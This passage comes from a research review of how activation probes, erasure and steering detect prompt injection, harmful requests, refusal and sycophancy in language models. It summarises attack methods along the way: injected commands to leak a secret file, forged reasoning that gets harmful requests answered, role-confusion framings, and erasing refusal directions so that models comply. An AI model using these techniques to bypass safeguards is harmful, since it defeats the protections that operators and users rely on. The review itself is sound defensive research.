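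The adapted version of J-Lens also read activations from the response. When an attack fails, the model often describes or refuses it, so J-Lens could pick up concepts related to the attack from the model's own words. This would help it on failed attacks but not successful ones.

#### Looking for the wrong action instead

When a model follows an injected instruction, it usually makes a tool call the user didn't want, so an operator might try to detect wrong tool calls directly. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained linear probes on runs without attacks to predict whether the next tool call would be incorrect, then tested the probes under attack.

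On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.695 without an attack and 0.702 under prompt injection. It fell to 0.431, slightly worse than guessing, under an attack called system override. The model's average uncertainty about the tokens of the tool call still gave an AUROC of 0.758 under that attack, but this measure has an advantage because it uses the finished call, while the probe uses the activation before the call. The drops were smaller on the other two models.

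The error labels come from comparing each call with a reference solution, so they also include mistakes unrelated to the attacker. These probes were mediocre even on ordinary runs, so their results are weak evidence about whether activations contain a signal for following injected instructions.

### Text that the model takes for the user's

The claim that very different injections work for the same reason rests mainly on *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Special markers in a model's input show which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool, the model's reasoning or its answers. But Ye and colleagues argue that the model infers the source mainly from how the text sounds, and gives it the authority of the source it sounds like.

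To measure this, Ye and colleagues took passages from the web and made five copies of each, one inside each kind of role marker. They then trained a linear probe to predict the marker from each token's activation. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. They call the probability the probe gives to the user role a token's "Userness", and the probability it gives to the reasoning role its "CoTness", after chain of thought.

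Real user messages were then put inside tool markers. On four models, Userness was 76–88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the models relied on the markers, Userness should have been close to zero.

Userness also predicted whether attacks succeeded. The researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They wrapped the command in 212 different framings, some of which simply labeled the text as coming from the user, and measured Userness on the command's own tokens. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Since the command was always the same, its wording can't explain the difference. But a framing could raise Userness and make the model more likely to comply for a separate reason, so moving the activations along the Userness direction would be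 a more direct test.

A second attack added forged reasoning to a harmful request. Absurd arguments, such as that the model could help make cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the arguments but rewrote them without the style of the model's reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

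Role confusion could explain why a model follows injected instructions to make a payment, leak information or change a format, since each might sound enough like the owner. But the agent experiment varied only the framing, and the attacker always wanted the same file. It shows that many framings can work through one internal property, but it didn't test whether the model represents obedience to different commands in the same way. The forged reasoning worked because it resembled a different role, so even role confusion may involve several directions.

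### Separate signals for presence and success

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that linear probes can distinguish runs in which a model follows an injected instruction from runs in which it carries out its original task. The signal generalizes across models, injection templates and payloads (the tasks the attacker wants done). Steering along a single direction also made models keep to the original instruction more often. This is the most direct evidence of a shared internal variable for following injected instructions, although the direction might work by making the model favor its first instruction in general.

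Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for the presence of an injection and for its success. Their probes are linear but read attention instead of activations. For each attention head, they computed

r = (attention to the developer's instruction) / (attention to the instruction and the data together)

at the last token of the prompt. The existence probe learned from clean and injected prompts. The breach probe learned only from injected ones, and had to separate the injections that the model followed from those it ignored.

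The existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. Among injected prompts, its score predicted with an AUROC of only 0.707 whether the model would follow the injection, while the breach probe's AUROC was 0.953. This comparison excludes clean prompts, which would inflate the result, so it is much better evidence of a signal for following than the result of a success probe tested on all inputs. The signal is also available before the model starts to respond.

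The weights of the two probes were nearly at right angles, and the probes mostly used different attention heads. Qin and colleagues infer that detecting an injection and following it are distinct inside the model. The angle alone is weak support, as it was for truth probes, but the difference between 0.707 and 0.953 supports the same conclusion. A single probe trained on all the data, with only followed injections as positives, reached 0.949, so one linear boundary was almost enough, provided the labels recorded whether the injection was followed.

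The distinction matters to an operator who doesn't want to refuse requests unnecessarily. On a sentiment classification task, Qwen3-8B with the weakest prompt resisted 322 of 500 attacks, but the existence probe rejected all 322. Requiring the breach probe to fire as well cut the rejection rate for these resisted attacks to 12.4%, while 1.6% of all attacks succeeded and got past the defense. In a test of 50 attacks on a somewhat stronger prompt, an attacker who could see the breach probe's score and optimize against it got 24% through.

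Qin and colleagues tested whether the existence probe transfers between six types of attack, including plain requests, claims that the original task was finished and false claims of administrator authority. A probe trained on any one type detected every other with an AUROC of 1.000. The types were less different than they sound, since all the templates ended with the same demand to output nothing else. This result also only covers detecting that an injected instruction is present. An equivalent test for whether the model follows the instruction would involve training the breach probe on some attack types and applying it to others.

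The behavior labeled as a breach was also fairly uniform. These injections all told the model to reply with an exact string, such as a film quote or "haha pwned!", so following one always meant abandoning the task and copying the string. As in the experiments on conflicting instructions, some of the 0.953 score may also come from the probe detecting which attacks tend to work.

### Is following one state or many?

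The evidence for a single linear signal is stronger for exposure to injected instructions than for following them. Exposure probes transferred to new attacks, tasks, system prompts and languages. The best results on following come from experiments in which the attacker always wanted the same kind of thing, so they are weak evidence for one signal across a category that includes payments, leaks and changes of format. The workshop paper's transfer across payloads is the main exception, though the strength of that evidence depends on how different the payloads were.

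Probes for compliance with ordinary instructions transferred poorly to new types of instruction, which is a reason to expect that following injected instructions involves several internal states rather than one. Obeying an injected request for JSON probably uses much of the same machinery as obeying a user's request for JSON. If the model has no general variable for compliance, it would be surprising if it had one for compliance with injected instructions.

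But the commands could still share an earlier step. The model might first estimate whether a piece of text comes from someone with authority, and only then work out how to carry out the instruction. Payments, leaks and format changes would all depend on that estimate and then diverge. A probe on the injected text might find one direction for all three, while a probe on the response would find a separate direction for each. Dong and colleagues' defense is weak evidence for this, because one short passage blocked attacks with different goals in both banking and travel tasks. However, a written warning could also stop each kind of action through a different mechanism.

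A high estimate of authority doesn't mean the model will follow the instruction. In the experiment on uploading a file, about 30% of the attacks with the highest Userness still failed. The owner's real requests should also score high, so the measure can only work as a detector on text that the operator knows came from a tool. The operator can usually identify this text, because the software that calls the tools receives their output.

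Researchers could test whether a model has a shared internal state for following injected instructions by giving it commands to make payments, leak information and change formats, all in the same framings. They would keep the runs in which the model obeyed and those in which it ignored the command, train a probe to tell them apart on two of the three kinds of command, and test it on the third. A baseline that uses only the framing and the command would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from recognizing attacks that usually work. If the probe clearly beat the baseline on the third kind, an operator could expect it to catch at least some unanticipated commands.

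## Control experiments: what a probe learned besides the behavior

A probe may detect a kind of command missing from its training data without having learned anything about obedience. For example, we can add a fourth number to the toy model of obeyed requests, 1 for long emails and 0 for short ones. Suppose that, because of how the dataset was built, all the attacks are in long emails and all the harmless emails are short. An obeyed payment request is then (1, 0, 0, 1), a leak (0, 1, 0, 1), a format change (0, 0, 1, 1) and a harmless email (0, 0, 0, 0).

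Training a probe on payments and leaks by taking the difference of class means gives weights (½, ½, 0, 1). The training attacks score 1.5 and the harmless training emails score 0, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. Format changes score 1, so the probe catches them even though its training data included none. But it also flags a long harmless email, which scores 1, and misses an obeyed payment request in a short email, which scores only 0.5.

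Email length is a shortcut here because it correlates with the label in the data but isn't the behavior itself. Probes for heterogeneous categories are especially prone to learning shortcuts. With k equally common subtypes, the difference of class means gives each subtype's own direction a weight of 1/k, while a shortcut that they all share gets a weight of 1. The probe therefore depends more on shared features of the dataset when the subtypes have less in common inside the model. Held-out examples from the same dataset won't reveal this, because the shortcut works on them too.

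### Passing the test without the model

Probes for exposure to injections, notably those of Dong and colleagues, transferred better than almost any others. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined how much of this success could come from shortcuts. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. They then trained standard probes with Dong and colleagues' method.

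In that method, a positive example is a moment when the agent has just read an injection. The negative examples are the other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the positives in more than the injection. They come at other stages of the conversation, and the agent has usually read less text immediately before them.

Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, without using activations or the words in the conversation. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on new tasks in applications that the training data covered, and 0.91–0.96 in applications it didn't. The standard probes scored 0.97–1.00.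 The position features alone scored 0.80–0.86.

The baseline transfers to new applications almost as well as the probes do, presumably because AgentDojo places injections at similar moments in every application. Transfer between applications is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had found a more extreme case in an agent that reads web pages as both text and screenshots. When the injection was in the text, four numbers gave an AUROC of 1.000, while probes on the activations reached only 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four was the difference in prompt length from the clean version of the same step, which guarantees a perfect score because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. Unlike Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers, it can't be computed without a clean version, which a real monitor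 would not have.

Li and colleagues' test on visible banners is more informative. Their probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish, keeping the screenshot, position, font and color the same. The probe couldn't tell the malicious banners from the gibberish (0.489), but it easily told them from blank rectangles (0.990). It seems to have learned mainly to detect banners with writing on them. It scored 0.718 when comparing malicious banners with ones containing harmless commands, so it may also respond somewhat to the content. Each comparison used only 20 malicious banners, and there were only five different harmless commands.

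### One attack and its harmless doubles

Kale and Vishwanath built similar comparisons for text. In one example, a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a file. The assistant opens it, and the researchers vary the file's contents.

| What the file contains | Should the probe flag it? | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack: the bill and a formatted block, signed with the user's name, telling the assistant to first send a transaction to a certain account | Yes | The probe misses even obvious injections |
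| Clean twin: the bill alone | No | The probe responds to the moment in the conversation |
| Look-alike: the same block and signature around a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday | No | The probe responds to the formatting |
| Plain-text attack: the request for the transaction without the block | Yes | The probe relies on the formatting |
| Harmless instruction: a line asking the reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No | The probe responds to anything phrased as an instruction |

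The standard probes learned something about the injection, since they ranked real attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. But at the default probability threshold of 0.5, they also flagged most of the harmless cases.

Kale and Vishwanath then changed the training data. For each attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as matched negatives, and the plain-text attack as another positive. They also added every moment from runs without an attack. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across the six models.

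| Test case | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes also used a different fitting procedure, but this explains only part of the improvement. Probes fitted with that procedure on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

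Position and formatting were separate shortcuts. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. The match also mattered more than the amount of data. Adding the same number of clean moments from other stages of the conversation left 45% of twins flagged, compared with 22% when the added moments were twins.

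The improvement from matched negatives was fairly specific to the format they covered. The improved probe flagged 11% of harmless notices in that format, but 49% in familiar applications when the notices followed a "TODO:" or a fake system-message heading.

In new applications, the share of plain-text attacks flagged fell from 95% to 58%. Much of this drop is a threshold problem, because the improved probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did (0.85 against 0.78). The toy model suggests another possible cause. If every harmless email in training is as long as the attacks, the weights become (½, ½, 0, 0), and format changes score the same as harmless email. The earlier probe caught format changes only because of their length. Removing a shortcut can therefore make transfer look worse even though the test better measures whether the probe detects the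 behavior.

Matched negatives also don't guarantee that the probe detects more than wording. A classifier trained on the same improved data, using counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, separated attacks from twins in familiar applications with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the probe. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account details within an application, which may raise both scores. The probe did better only on plain-text attacks, where it scored 0.98 against 0.95 in familiar applications and 0.85 against 0.78 in new ones. That is the best sign in these experiments that it detects more than wording, but all the labels mark whether an injection is present, not whether the agent obeys it.

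### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers can match negatives only on shortcuts they have thought of. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a broader test that removes one dataset at a time. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and harmless material such as Enron's corporate email. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Because every Enron email is harmless, a probe that recognizes their formatting would label them all correctly even if it couldn't detect attacks.

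Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, so prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

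Part of the gap may come from how Fomin computed the AUROC. The 0.912 figure pools scores from many probes, one for each omitted dataset, and scores from different probes may not be comparable. Results for single datasets avoid this problem but depend on the threshold. For six datasets, Fomin compared accuracy on new prompts when their source was in the training data with accuracy when the whole source was left out. The difference ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

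Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using activations, and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right only 14% of the time. This shows only that a probe could use dataset identity. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUROC fell by 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

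Removing all information about the dataset isn't a solution either. When Fomin erased the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Erasing the predictive directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of injections in tool results. The drop makes sense if a direction for "instruction inside a tool result" identifies both a dataset and a type of attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

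### Trigger words and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) edited individual prompts to find out what probes for harmful requests rely on. Their classifiers, trained on activations from harmful requests and ordinary prompts, were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples. A much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate.

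GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still classified 63–92% of these edited requests as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the classifiers labeled at most 17% of them malicious. On a separate set of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false positive rate was 40–80%.

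Some of the rewritten requests were odd because GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and this oddness may explain some of the false alarms. But the training data also contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so the classifiers could do well in training without learning to tell the two apart. A small neural network failed on the rewritten requests about as badly as the linear classifiers, so a more flexible boundary doesn't fix the problem.

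The models themselves correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the harmful requests when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. Perhaps the training data caused the probes to miss a usable signal, or perhaps the models compute a clear judgment only when asked for one.

### A split category or a shortcut?

Wang and colleagues also trained a probe for Gemma-3-27B on one collection of forbidden questions and tested it on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. It flagged none of them but flagged 10% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset, so it gave some harmless prompts higher harm scores than anything in HarmBench. The probe may have learned to tell questions from commands, because the harmful training examples were questions, while the harmless ones were mostly commands, as HarmBench's requests are. Its failure on HarmBench therefore doesn't show that the model represents the two sets of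 harms separately.

Poor transfer can mean that the model represents the subtypes separately, or that the probe learned a shortcut that doesn't hold in the new data. It is worth finding out which, because an operator would train a separate probe for each subtype in the first case and improve the training data in the second.

The researcher can first test the probe on the subtype it was trained on. If it flags the clean twins and look-alikes of its training attacks, it relies on a shortcut, and its failure on other subtypes is not yet evidence about the model. The researcher can then retrain it with matched negatives and repeat the transfer test. If transfer improves, the shortcut had kept the probe from learning a signal that the subtypes share. If the probe now classifies its own subtype's matched negatives correctly but still fails on the new subtype, it is more likely that the model represents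 the two subtypes separately.

Another useful control is to compare a probe's accuracy on a new dataset of a familiar subtype with its accuracy on an entirely new subtype. Fomin did this by leaving whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when one of the two datasets was left out and 44.6% when both were, as we'd expect if harmful requests had their own representation, or at least their own style. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the rest of the category lowered accuracy by one point or less. Training on other jailbreaks had apparently done little to help the probe detect a new set of jailbreaks, so the failures in these two categories don't follow category boundaries. Detection rates also varied widely within a category. With a single dataset left out, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of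 those in HarmBench.

Text baselines can show whether a test can reveal anything about activations. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a word-counting classifier without access to the rules had an AUROC of 0.982 on a benchmark for detecting rule violations. On another benchmark, the paper used pairs with identical rule text and opposite labels, and the AUROC of every word-based feature fell to 0.5. A probe that succeeds on such pairs must be using more than the words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a related control, which tests whether adding activations to a classifier that already has text features improves its predictions.

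Holding out a topic does not rule out every shortcut. *ObserverBench* (2026) rejected one of its own safety tests because a word-frequency baseline solved it even with a family of topics held out. The shortcut was common to all the topics, just as length was common to all three kinds of obeyed request in the toy model.

Where a probe reads the activations can also make a category look split. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) computed a separate direction for malicious prompts from each of several datasets. On Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18, and a direction computed from all but one dataset had an AUROC of 0.74 on the remaining one. They then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. The average cosine rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to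 0.93.

The attacks and labels were the same in both cases, so neither a fixed split in the model nor a shortcut in the data fully explains the original result. Almost any added text raised the AUROC to about 0.93 on this test, even text that didn't ask for a classification. Much of the improvement may come from reading every prompt at the same final word instead of at the user's last word. Llama and Qwen already had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without the added text. The experiment doesn't show that Gemma already had a single variable for malicious input, because the added text may have led the model to compute one.

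### Whether more data closes the gap

Some researchers think probes look unreliable mainly because the available datasets are small and too easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets of up to a million examples from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces those two words with "stage money". To prevent new shortcuts, they tracked words that kept appearing under one label and used them under the other label in later pairs.

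With these shortcuts largely removed, probes still improved steadily. On true and false statements, a probe that reads all layers and every token reached an AUROC of 0.82 on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.94 on one with 72 billion, with a million labels each. The probe took about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on the smaller model, but only 240 on the larger one. Linear probes on a single token followed a similar pattern but improved more gradually as labels were added. A probe may therefore do badly on matched pairs just because it has too few labels or reads a small model.

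Wu and Wei's results show that probes can fit a category without relying on the obvious word shortcuts. But their test examples came from the same six constructions as the training examples, so the results don't show that more labels help with a subtype missing from training.

The type of variety in the training data seems to matter. Kale and Vishwanath found that adding a third training application changed the AUROC against clean twins in new applications by at most 0.04, and usually lowered it. Training on six attack templates instead of one raised the share of plain-text attacks flagged in new applications from 30–55% to 51–81%. Adding templates made any one format a less reliable clue, which adding applications did not do because the attacks kept the same form. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested separate language models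 as monitors rather than probes, and found that more diverse training reliably improved the detection of scheming but had little or even a negative effect on the detection of some other kinds of failure.

Easily collected data may lack the right variety. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails. Adding 1,750 harmless emails raised the average AUROC of their best probes by 0.045 on the same dataset, but by only 0.012 on text messages, where the probes also caught slightly less spam at a false positive rate of 1%. Doubling the number of spam examples with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Performance declined when synthetic examples increased the number ten or twenty times, apparently because the probes were learning the style of the model that wrote them.

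## Interventions: removing and adding directions for refusal, harm, flattery and misalignment

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect something that has no effect on the model's behavior. Erasure and steering can test for an effect. Erasure removes a direction to test whether it is necessary. If the behavior continues, the model didn't need what lay along that direction. Steering adds the direction to test whether it is sufficient. If the behavior appears where it normally wouldn't, a push along the direction is enough to cause it.

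### Detecting, erasing and adding

Suppose each email produces an activation with three entries, and the assistant obeys a planted instruction whenever the first and third entries add up to more than 1. Emails with instructions that the assistant obeys produce (2, 2, 0), and harmless emails produce (0, 0, 0). The second entry indicates that the email contains an instruction, but no later layer uses it.

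| Entry | Probe on this entry | Erasing it from obeyed requests | Adding 2 to it in harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Perfect | Stops obedience | Causes obedience |
| Second | Perfect | No effect | No effect |
| Third | Chance | No effect | Causes obedience |

The second entry can be used to detect obedience, but changing it doesn't affect whether the model obeys. Changing the third entry does, although that entry can't be used for detection because ordinary emails never activate it. Steering experiments on real models can find directions like the third, since adding a large enough vector can push activations to values that no normal input produces.

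Testing only detection and steering can therefore be misleading. A probe with weights (0, 2, 1) separates the two classes perfectly, and adding twice those weights to a harmless email makes the assistant obey. But erasing that direction from an obeyed request leaves (2, 0.4, −0.8), and the assistant still obeys because the first and third entries still add up to 1.2.

Erasure can also mislead because it can miss information that the model stores elsewhere, or seem to succeed because it damages the model in general. Good experiments therefore also erase random directions for comparison.

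### Refusal: one direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested both removing and adding a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each token between the instruction and the reply. From the resulting directions, they picked the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else.

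Erasing the chosen direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

The researchers selected the direction for these effects, so the experiment shows that such a direction exists, but not that it is the only one. They also say that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A probe on the harmfulness direction might catch those jailbreaks, which a probe on the refusal direction would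 miss.

#### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more refusal directions by optimization rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and erasing it stopped them, while penalizing changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues' method had lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The optimized directions reduced this drop by 40% on average, so the original direction had apparently included something besides refusal.

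They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal, although the weakest directions controlled it less effectively as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

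A single mechanism can produce a complete five-dimensional cone. Suppose a later layer refuses whenever five entries add up to more than 4.5, and a harmful request sets each entry to 1 while a harmless one sets each to 0. Erasing any one entry of the harmful request lowers the sum from 5 to 4 and stops the refusal. Adding 5 to any one entry of the harmless request causes a refusal. The same holds for every mixture of the five directions with nonnegative weights, scaled to length 1, because erasing it lowers the sum by at least 1 and adding 5 times it raises the sum by at least 5.

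Wollschläger and colleagues recognized that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When they erased a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, the standard direction also weakened in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore searched for directions that could be erased without changing each other's strength at any layer. They found several, though each additional one was less effective at stopping refusals when erased. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together stopped more refusals, and erasing four stopped more than erasing the standard direction.

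They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The toy sum suggests a more cautious reading, that several separate inputs feed one later decision. Erasing more inputs would stop more refusals in that case too. The researchers also trained every direction to reproduce the same target replies, which they had generated with the standard direction. They note that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

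#### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

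Adding almost any of these directions produced refusals at a similar rate, but in different styles. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the one for incomplete questions made it say briefly that it was confused. Joad and colleagues describe the shared effect on refusal as a single control knob. However, the steering was so strong that most directions made the models refuse over 90% of even harmless prompts, which leaves little room for differences in rate to appear. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions on Qwen-7B, which left refusals at about 50%, the rate the test set was built to have without steering.

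The directions differed more in their effects when they were erased. On Gemma, erasing the direction for any one category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 39% for the best single-category direction and 70% for the mixed one. On Qwen, they were 74% and 87%.

Suppose each category's direction is c + sᵢ, where c is shared by all categories and sᵢ is specific to one, and all these vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Erasing one category's direction removes only half of the shared component from another category's activations. In the average of all 11 directions, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and erasing that average removes the shared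 component completely.

If the categories shared nothing, erasing their average direction would leave 10/11 of each category's own signal, and most refusals should survive. Erasing the mixed direction worked, which is good evidence that the model uses something common to these refusals, even though their separate directions differ. Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar pattern, in which a core set was shared by all the categories and many others were specific to one or a few.

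Joad and colleagues report that erasing the direction for general safety refusals, the closest to the one that Arditi and colleagues found, turned only 2–14% of refusals into answers. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. It also doesn't fit well with Joad and colleagues' own report that erasing this direction made safety refusals collapse. The difference may depend on which refusals each test included.

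### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmful content more finely, into 55 subcategories such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained a linear probe for each subcategory on Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probes' weight vectors.

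This would make harm far more unified than refusal. If the 55 vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine ρ, the best single direction accounts for a share (1 + 54ρ)/55, which reaches 95% when ρ is about 0.95. But each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones, and all 55 used the same ten harmless prompts. Part of what the probes share may therefore be whatever distinguishes those harmless prompts from other prompts. The probes averaged only 65% accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets.

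Interventions produced mixed evidence on whether the model uses these directions. Erasing all 55 directions changed the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 89% to 91%. If the model had needed them to recognize harm and refuse, that share should have fallen. New probes trained after erasing each original direction were still highly accurate, so the information was also available outside that direction. Shah and colleagues erased the directions at only five layers, rather than at every layer as Arditi and colleagues did, so the other layers may have restored the signal.

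Steering had a much larger effect. Subtracting the main direction raised the share of safe replies to 100% at the best setting and cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. So a direction that the model apparently doesn't need can still change its behavior. The change is hard to interpret because the calculation that produces the main direction doesn't determine its sign. Unless the researchers fixed the sign separately, subtracting the direction could have either weakened or strengthened the model's representation of harm.

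### Flattery, agreement and praise

People call a model sycophantic both when it repeats a user's mistake and when it lavishes praise on the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviors share a mechanism. They counted a reply as sycophantic agreement if the model agreed with a user who said that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine agreement if the user said 6. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They added praise to some of the replies, whether or not the user was right.

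Each behavior's direction in Qwen3-30B was a difference of class means. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2–10, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine with both stayed below 0.2 throughout the model.

Steering affected each behavior separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and no other behavior by more than about one point. Adding the praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and agreement by less than half a point. The effects were also separate in two smaller models, though less so in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

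The results for praise are good evidence against a single mechanism for sycophancy. An operator who trained a probe on sycophantic agreement shouldn't expect it to catch flattery. However, praise was easier to isolate because the researchers inserted it as text, and neither of the more natural benchmarks they used contained praise.

The split between the two kinds of agreement has a simpler explanation than two mechanisms for agreeing. Write each reply as two numbers, the first +1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and the second +1 if its answer is true and −1 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is at (1, −1), genuine agreement at (1, 1), and the two kinds of disagreement at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

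sycophantic agreement: (4/3, −4/3)

genuine agreement: (4/3, 4/3)

These directions are exactly at right angles, although both use the same agreement variable. In an early layer that represents agreement but not yet truth, both would be (4/3, 0), with a cosine of 1. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern.

It could also account for the selective steering. Adding the first vector pushes the model toward agreeing and toward a false answer. Both pushes favor repeating the user's claim when the user is wrong, but they work against each other when the user is right. Sycophantic agreement would therefore rise while genuine agreement barely changed.

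Vennemeyer and colleagues also erased the directions for one behavior at a time and found that only that behavior became undetectable in the later layers. They tested whether a linear score could still detect the behavior, not whether the model stopped agreeing or praising, so the result doesn't show that the directions are necessary for the behavior.

Earlier researchers had steered sycophancy as a whole with one vector. That is consistent with the split, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior in the mixture. Adding (1, 1, 1) to the toy model of obeyed requests likewise turned on payments, leaks and format changes together.

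### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

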